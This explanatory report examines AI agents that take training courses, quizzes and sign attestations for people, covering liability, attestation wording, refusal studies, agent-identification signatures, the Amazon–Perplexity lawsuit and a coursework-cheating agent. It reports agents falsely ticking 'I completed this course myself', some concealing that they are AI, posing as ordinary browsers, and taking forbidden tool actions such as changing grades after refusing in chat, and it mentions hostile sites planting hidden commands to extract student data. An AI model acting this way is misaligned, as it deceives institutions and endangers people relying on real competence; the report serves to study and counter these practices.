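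The evidence on whether fines deter AI errors in court cases is mixed. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin now lists more than 1,600 court cases involving such errors. It concludes that modest fines didn't slow their spread. The Kansas judge had cited a count of 509 in November 2025. But lawyers' use of AI probably grew a lot in that time, and people got better at noticing fake citations, so there might have been more cases without the fines.

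The fines were small given how much time lawyers can save by not checking. A lawyer who skips five hours of checking at $300 an hour saves $1,500. A $2,500 fine outweighs that saving only if her chance of being fined is above 60%. If she also faces a suspension that would cost her $100,000, a chance of about 1.5% is enough. These figures are illustrative and leave out the harm to her reputation, but they suggest the Ninth Circuit's suspensions will deter more lawyers than its fines.

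Deterrence also requires that the person could have acted differently. Michael Doell, the most junior signer in *Lexos*, had the job of making minor edits to the work of a lawyer with 30 years' experience, and nobody expected him to check its substance. The judge found that he had broken the rule but that his superiors had put him in an "untenable position", and imposed no further sanction. A federal judge in Delaware sanctioned two lawyers but spared their local colleague, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

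Elish's objection is strong when an employer gives a manager 300 documents a day and an agent to help her, then blames her for missing an error. She couldn't have read them all, and the employer knew it or could have worked it out. The objection is weak when a worker secretly has an agent take her safety course, because that is entirely her choice. Before disciplining anyone, an employer should find out whether the person had enough time and information to do the task and could have refused to sign without being punished. If not, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the work.

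Legal liability can't provide evidence that a person is competent or was paying attention. A court can order a hospital to pay for a nurse's wrong dose, but the next hospital can't learn from that order whether the nurse can calculate one. Knowing that someone will pay may be enough for a lender who worries only about money, but patients and passengers need someone to have done the work.

### One engineer, one injury

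Suppose an engineer at the aircraft manufacturer has an agent that takes her yearly safety course in March and ticks "I completed this course myself". In May the same agent reviews a drawing of a bracket and approves it under her name, with the words "I have reviewed this drawing". She never opens the course or the drawing. The drawing specifies a bolt that is too weak, and in July the bracket breaks and injures a technician in the factory.

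| | Safety course | Design review |
|---|---|---|
| Non-delegable duty | Matters only if the missing training contributed to the injury | The manufacturer is probably liable to the technician |
| Duty of personal performance | Breach in March, if the rules required her to take part | Depends on company procedure and any licensing rules |
| Statement of fact | False | False |

Under English law, the technician would normally claim against the manufacturer, which owes its employees a safe system of work. The manufacturer couldn't avoid liability by showing that the engineer was well qualified or that another company made the agent. It might argue that one bad review was casual carelessness and not a failure of the system, a limit on the duty that courts have long recognised. That argument would probably not help much, because the manufacturer would still be vicariously liable for its engineer's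 negligence. It could then seek a contribution from the agent's developer, if the developer was also liable to the technician. In the United States, workers' compensation would usually pay the technician regardless of fault, but would also usually bar a negligence claim against the employer.

The false training record may make no difference to this claim. If the course covered fire exits and protective clothing, taking it wouldn't have made her notice a weak bolt. The manufacturer would still have a false record and may have broken a rule requiring its staff to participate. Any such breach was complete in March, regardless of the quiz score.

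It is harder to say whether she had to review the drawing personally. American licensing rules generally let engineers seal other people's work only if they directed and controlled it. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people, a Missouri appeal court upheld findings against the engineer who had sealed the drawings. He remained responsible for the work he had relied on others to do. Many engineers in manufacturing don't need a licence, though, so the company's procedure may be the only rule that applies. If that procedure just says that drawings "must be reviewed", she could argue that her agent reviewed this one.

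She couldn't make that argument about "I have reviewed this drawing", because she never opened it. Her employer could dismiss her for that alone. If she knew about the statement and the manufacturer had to submit it to the aviation regulator, she might also face prosecution.

If the agent had noticed the weak bolt and the designer had corrected it before anyone got hurt, the technician would have no claim and the manufacturer would owe nothing under its non-delegable duty. Using the agent for the course would still breach any rule requiring her to take part, and both statements would still be false. An employer that looks only for harm would never discover the breach or the false statements, and would go on treating her as someone who knows the safety rules and checks drawings.

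If her manager had assigned her 60 drawings a day and encouraged her to use the agent, the manager and the company should bear most of the blame for the review. They would still be much less to blame for the course if they had given her time to take it.

### Wording that states what the person did

A good attestation describes acts that the signer can remember and someone else could check. For the safety course, it might read:

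> I took this course myself on [date]. I watched the videos and answered every test question. I used AI only to explain [topics, or "nothing"]. No other person or AI agent opened pages, answered questions or ticked this box for me.

For the design review, the engineer should also say what she left out:

> On [date] I opened revision [number] of this drawing. I checked the bolt sizes and the load calculation myself, against [documents]. [Name of tool] checked the dimensions and part numbers, and I read its report. I did not check [items]. I had enough time to do this and could have refused to sign.

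The second version rightly allows AI help. The UK taskforce warned that professionals could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have, so a complete ban could also create a legal risk. Anyone relying on the drawing can also see which parts no human checked, and can send it back if the load calculation is one of them.

Courts have begun to write similar statements. *Ninth Circuit draws the line on AI briefs*, a Reddit post by adversecounsel (2026), summarises the one that the judges in *Lnu* imposed on the two lawyers and their whole firm for two years. Each filing must disclose whether anyone used generative AI and name the tool. The lawyer who signs must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that she personally reviewed the filing and that all citations and quotations refer to existing authority. As summarised, this wording would let a lawyer truthfully certify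 that every case exists without knowing whether any of them supports her argument. Yet the judges thought that real cases cited for points they don't support may prove more dangerous than invented ones, because they are harder to spot. The wording "I read each cited case and it supports the point I cite it for" would close this gap.

The signer should vouch only for what she knows. A manager can state what she did herself and add, "I asked each member of my team whether they used AI, and they answered as follows." The form also needs a button for "I have not done this", which sends the task back without a penalty. The Kansas judge pointed out that lawyers who hadn't read the briefs didn't have to sign them, but a junior employee may not feel free to refuse unless the form offers her a way to do so.

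An employer shouldn't expect a form's wording or layout to make people honest. Later experiments failed to confirm a well-known 2012 study's finding that people reported more truthfully if they signed at the top of a form instead of the bottom, and the journal retracted the study in 2021 over evidence of fabricated data.

An agent can also fill in every blank in these statements, including the date and the list of items that nobody checked. For low-risk courses, the employer can accept that and question a few people at random about what they declared. For the bracket, the engineer should make her statement aloud to a colleague with the drawing open, and the colleague should ask how she checked the bolt.

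## What AI companies and sellers of cheating tools can be made to do

An agent could refuse to tick "I completed this course myself" for someone, and it could identify itself to the training site so that the site can block it. Educators have asked AI companies for both kinds of measure. Mills, the writing teacher who tried Comet on Canvas quizzes, suggests that companies tell their agents to do no work while logged in to a student's account on a learning platform. They could put this in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user types anything. As an alternative, she suggests labeling agents so that websites can block or limit them.

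In October 2025, the Modern Language Association (MLA), the main US body for teachers of languages and literature, issued a statement from a task force that includes Mills. Downes, who writes about online learning, quotes its demand that institutions have "the ability and option to block agentic AI when needed". In the MLA's *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (2025), Mills says that students will still find ways to cheat, but that companies shouldn't make fraud easy and leave teachers to deal with it.

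The usual alternative is to bring students back into a classroom, but Mills says jobs, children or disabilities keep many students at California's community colleges from campus. In 2023, 57% of these colleges' courses were fully online. Mills told 404 Media that students who can't come to campus lose the most if employers stop trusting online courses.

### The companies' replies

Perplexity has advertised its Comet browser for the use that educators object to. The Verge's *Tech companies don’t care that students use their AI agents to cheat* describes an Instagram advert from October 2025 in which an actor tells students that the browser can take quizzes for them. When someone posted a video of the agent doing homework, Perplexity's chief executive shared it with the comment "Absolutely don't do this." A spokesperson said that people had used every learning tool since the abacus to cheat,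 and that cheaters "ultimately only cheat themselves". This is wrong about certifying tasks, because if a nurse has an agent take her test on dose calculation, her patients bear most of the risk.

Perplexity gave The New York Times a more serious answer in August 2026. It said that making agents identify themselves on learning platforms "would put the student's privacy and security at risk", according to rawveg's essay. The privacy argument is weak because the student has already logged in under her own name, so the platform would learn only that software is acting for her. That could still reveal something private if she uses an agent because of a disability, so the platform should limit who can see that she is using one.

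The security half of the argument is stronger. If agents carried a label, a hostile site could use it to time hidden commands, for instance to make the agent send out the student's data. That is a reason not to require the label on every website, but it hardly justifies withholding it from a university's learning platform that requests it. Such a platform isn't normally hostile, and it could keep the label from other students who post there.

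OpenAI told The Verge that helping students use AI well is a "shared responsibility". It has added a study mode to ChatGPT that doesn't give answers, but students can leave it off. OpenAI's usage policies have prohibited academic dishonesty since October 2025. Despite this policy, The New York Times found the following summer that ChatGPT would write a student's paper.

Instructure, which owns Canvas, said it "will never be able to completely disallow AI agents", because it can't control programs on a student's own device. That is true, but it doesn't explain why Instructure shouldn't block the agents it can identify. When Yun Moh, an instructional designer, asked for a way to block agents, the company marked the request "Will not consider".

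Public complaints have worked at least once. In September 2025, Google paused a "homework help" button in its Chrome browser after teachers objected. Google said it was only testing the button as a shortcut to an existing image search. The search stayed available.

### How often agents refuse

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often current agents refuse to take a course, sit an exam or sign an attestation for someone. The Verge reported in 2025 that agents refused academic work inconsistently. OpenAI's Atlas browser hesitated until Mills told it to submit assignments without asking for permission.

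The survey trials described earlier measured how often agents complied, though with a different task. Gemini refused every time, while Claude and Perplexity's agent often complied. *A Penny for Your Prompts* also tested a prompt asking the agents to finish "naturally without being detected". On the ordinary survey, this wording cut Perplexity's completions from ten out of ten to two, and Claude's from five to three. An agent may be more likely to refuse someone who admits wanting to avoid detection than someone who just says "complete this for me".

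A larger study, *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026), found the same pattern in requests for help with research misconduct. It tested eight models on 1,080 improper requests, such as shortening a methods section so that it no longer mentions synthetic images. When the researchers asked whether a request would break the rules of research, the models correctly identified 92% of the improper ones. When the researchers simply made the requests, the models refused 85% of the most blatant ones but only 33% of the most disguised. The models had identified most of the disguised requests as misconduct when asked, so better recognition alone wouldn't have fixed the problem.

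A model that refuses a request in chat may also still carry it out when given tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests, first in plain chat and then with tools available, including a tool that could change a student's grade. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to a forbidden action once it had tools. The tool versions also told the models which tools to use, so the wording may explain part of the difference. All five models date from 2024 or 2025 and are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Current commercial agents may do better, but a company can't confirm that by testing refusals only in chat.

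Both studies support Mills's idea of using the system prompt. In the misconduct study, telling models to first consider whether a request would assist misconduct raised refusals from 58% to 87%, while wrong refusals of legitimate requests rose only from 2% to 6%. Safety reminders also reduced forbidden actions in all five models Gupta and colleagues tested, though barely in one.

Even a refusal rate of 87% wouldn't stop a determined student. A student who tried three agents, each refusing 87% of the time independently of the others, would have a 34% chance of finding at least one that took the course. In *Relying on LLMs* (2026), a small interview study of computer science students, two of the six who had used AI on quizzes said they would switch models if one refused. Refusals would probably do more to stop people who delegate on impulse.

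### Work an agent shouldn't refuse

An agent often can't tell from a page whether the task certifies anything. The same ten questions might be a graded test, a practice quiz or a trial by an instructor checking whether agents can pass. *EduZone* (2026), a framework for testing AI safety in schools, counts a request as exam cheating if the student explicitly shows an intent to gain an unfair advantage. That definition avoids accusing honest students, but it misses requests like "log in and complete my quiz", which don't state such an intent.

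The learning platform has much more information than the agent, including which quizzes are graded, which accounts belong to instructors and perhaps which students have permission to use assistive software. It could put a standard notice on each page that a person must complete herself, and AI companies could train their agents to stop there. In the survey trials, a similar request not to use AI stopped some agents but not all, so companies would have to agree on the notice and test whether their agents follow it.

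Disabled people need a workable exception to any block on agents. A student who can't use a keyboard may dictate her answers and have an agent enter them. She has done the task herself, though her session may look much like one in which the agent also chose the answers. The university could approve agents for her account, with a setting that lets them type and click but not suggest answers. Blocking every agent would be simpler but would shut her out of a course she is able to take.

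Attestations are easier to handle because an agent can stop at a box such as "I have read and understood this policy" and ask the user to tick it herself, without having to decide whether the statement is true. She can still lie, but she will have seen the statement. A truthful alternative on the form helps with agents too. In the survey trials, Perplexity's agent completed seven surveys that asked for a promise not to use AI, and each time it chose the option saying it couldn't guarantee this.

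### How an agent can identify itself

The easiest way to detect an agent is to ask respondents which AI tools they used. When a survey ended with this question, Claude and Perplexity's agent answered in 61 of 63 completed surveys that they were an AI or had used one, although two of those answers named the wrong product. A training provider could add such a question in a few minutes, but it won't catch agents that lie, as Westwood's did.

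To identify agents, websites need something they can check automatically. Every browser sends a short text naming itself, but any program can send Chrome's text. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents pass for ordinary browsers in this way, and that colleges found that Canvas's tools could not identify or block them.

A digital signature is much harder to fake. It works as follows:

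1. The AI company creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
2. Each time the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign details of the request, such as the site's name and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The site uses the public key to check the signature. Only someone with the private key could have made it, and the expiry time limits how long anyone could reuse a copy.
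4. The site then applies its own rule. It might let the agent read lessons but not submit tests, or record that an agent took part.

OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests like this in 2025. The signature can be the same for all of a company's users, so it needn't identify them.

A valid signature shows that a particular company's agent made the request, but an unsigned request may also come from an agent. An agent running on the student's own computer can move the mouse and press keys without signing anything, as one university teacher pointed out in a comment on Mills's post. Suppose 120 of the aircraft manufacturer's 1,000 course records are false, and agents that sign their requests produced 108 of them. The training site then blocks those agents. If half of the 108 workers take the course themselves and the other half switch to agents that don't sign, 66 false records remain,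 including the 12 that unsigned agents were already producing. That is a good result for an inexpensive measure, but if all 108 workers switch, all 120 false records remain.

California's colleges are also trying other technical measures. They recommend removing students' access tokens, which let software use Canvas without opening its pages. This blocks software that relies on the tokens, but not an agent that clicks through the site. Blocking agents on the campus network won't stop students from using them at home. Requiring a second login code won't help much either, since a student who wants an agent to do her work can enter the code herself.

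### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The best-known lawsuit over disguised agents is about shopping. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California, alleging that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing computers without authorisation. Perplexity argued that the agent acts for the customer and should be able to do what the customer can.

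In March 2026 the judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. She thought Amazon was likely to show that a customer's permission isn't enough when the site's owner has refused. The appeals court temporarily paused the order later that month. The order didn't settle whether Perplexity broke the law.

If other courts accept the judge's reasoning, a student couldn't authorise an agent to enter Canvas by giving it her password if Instructure had forbidden the agent. Instructure would still have to object, and perhaps sue. A small seller may give in without a trial, as Einstein's maker did when it withdrew the agent after cease-and-desist letters. But the same rule would let a shop block agents that compare prices or help blind customers. A law that required agents to identify themselves only on learning platforms and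 exam sites would do less harm.

### Silent Student

Some companies sell agents specifically to do coursework. In about September 2026, Eldorado Ignition, a Wyoming startup, began recruiting college students for an agent called Silent Student with the slogan "Your nights, back". According to The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026), a student logs in to her school account through the app and chooses a course, and the agent finds the assignments and enters the answers. It works with Canvas and Google Classroom. On Canvas it can also write essays and submit them once the student approves.

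A plan for one or two subjects costs $11.99 a month, and an unlimited plan costs $49.99. Someone who used the unlimited plan for 40 assignments over a four-month term would pay about $5 per assignment.

A video on the company's website showed the agent reading a graph in a chemistry problem and calculating the current through a resistor. The agent opened and submitted a mock assignment in 3 minutes and 33 seconds and got all eight graded items right. The company chose the assignment and published the video, so this doesn't show how often the agent succeeds in real courses, though Einstein did complete one entire course.

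Professors began criticising the service publicly in mid-November. Marc Watkins of the University of Mississippi wrote that anyone can now build a cheating tool with AI. Asked about the criticism, the company told a Korean newspaper that students memorise material for tests and then forget it, and that many repetitive assignments take hours but teach little. It also said that many students already use AI for this work and that "the final responsibility lies with the students".

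Some assignments probably teach little, and a student who has an agent do hers is responsible for that choice. But the seller is responsible too, because it designed the product to submit work under her name, advertised it for that purpose and charges her every month. On 17 November it also changed its terms to say that it may suspend or close the accounts of professors and teaching assistants without notice, which makes it harder for them to find out what the agent can do. A university that wants to test the agent should ask the company for permission, and treat a refusal as a reason to assume that the agent works.

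Universities can make their rules for students clearer, but those rules don't bind the companies that make or sell AI tools. In May, Queen's University in Canada announced that handing an assignment entirely to AI counts as ghostwriting, even in courses that allow AI.

### Laws against selling contract cheating

Providing or advertising cheating services became a crime in Ireland in 2019, in Australia in 2020 and in England in 2022. Legislators were thinking of essay mills, companies that pay people to write students' work, but the wording seems broad enough to cover software. Australia's law covers undertaking work that a student must do personally, and England's covers the service of completing all or part of an assignment for a student. Both laws apply to whoever provides the service, and neither seems to require that a human do the writing. If Silent Student sold subscriptions to students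 in either country, it would probably be breaking the law.

General-purpose agents are harder to judge, because their makers sell a tool with many honest uses and may not know what each user does with it. That defence is weaker when a company's adverts show its agent taking a quiz, because the company can't easily say it never expected students to use it that way. Plagiarism Today's *Perplexity Drops the Academic Integrity Mask* (2025) reports the view that one of Perplexity's adverts may have broken Australian law.

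These laws protect education and certain qualifications, so they would do little to stop anyone selling an agent that completes an employer's own training. A seller who advertised such an agent to the aircraft workers for their safety course would not clearly break any of these laws, though general fraud laws might apply.

There is little good evidence that such laws reduced supply. Plagiarism Today says they had no significant effect on essay mills, which had little to lose and often closed and reopened, but it gives no figures, so this is an informed opinion. Australia's regulator has also had internet providers block cheating sites, but counting blocked sites doesn't show whether students bought less work. A better test would compare prices and total visits, including visits to newly opened sites, before and after a law took effect, and make the same comparison in a country without one.

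Sellers of agents may be even harder to suppress than essay mills, because they don't need to recruit writers. If the large AI companies refused to supply them, they could use open-weight models. Payment companies and app stores could make it harder for these sellers to do business, and an AI company could close a seller's account if it found the seller using its model for coursework, but a small group could still start again under another name.

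Perplexity can't do that, because it has customers and partners to lose and is worth over $20 billion, according to Plagiarism Today. So laws and public pressure will probably change how large AI companies behave more than they change the sellers the laws were written for. That is still useful, because many people already have a general-purpose agent on their computer. If it refuses, a student has to find a cheating service, pay for it and trust it with her university login. Even a modest obstacle should stop some of the students who cheat mainly because it's easy.

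Universities and employers also have influence as customers. California State University signed a contract worth millions of dollars with OpenAI in 2025, according to IT之家. Matthew Kirschenbaum, who served on the MLA's task force with Mills, urges teachers to join the committees that sign such contracts. A buyer could require that the company's agents sign their requests to the buyer's learning platform, stop at graded tests and leave attestations to the user. The buyer should check that the agents comply by running the ten-run test described earlier after every major release.
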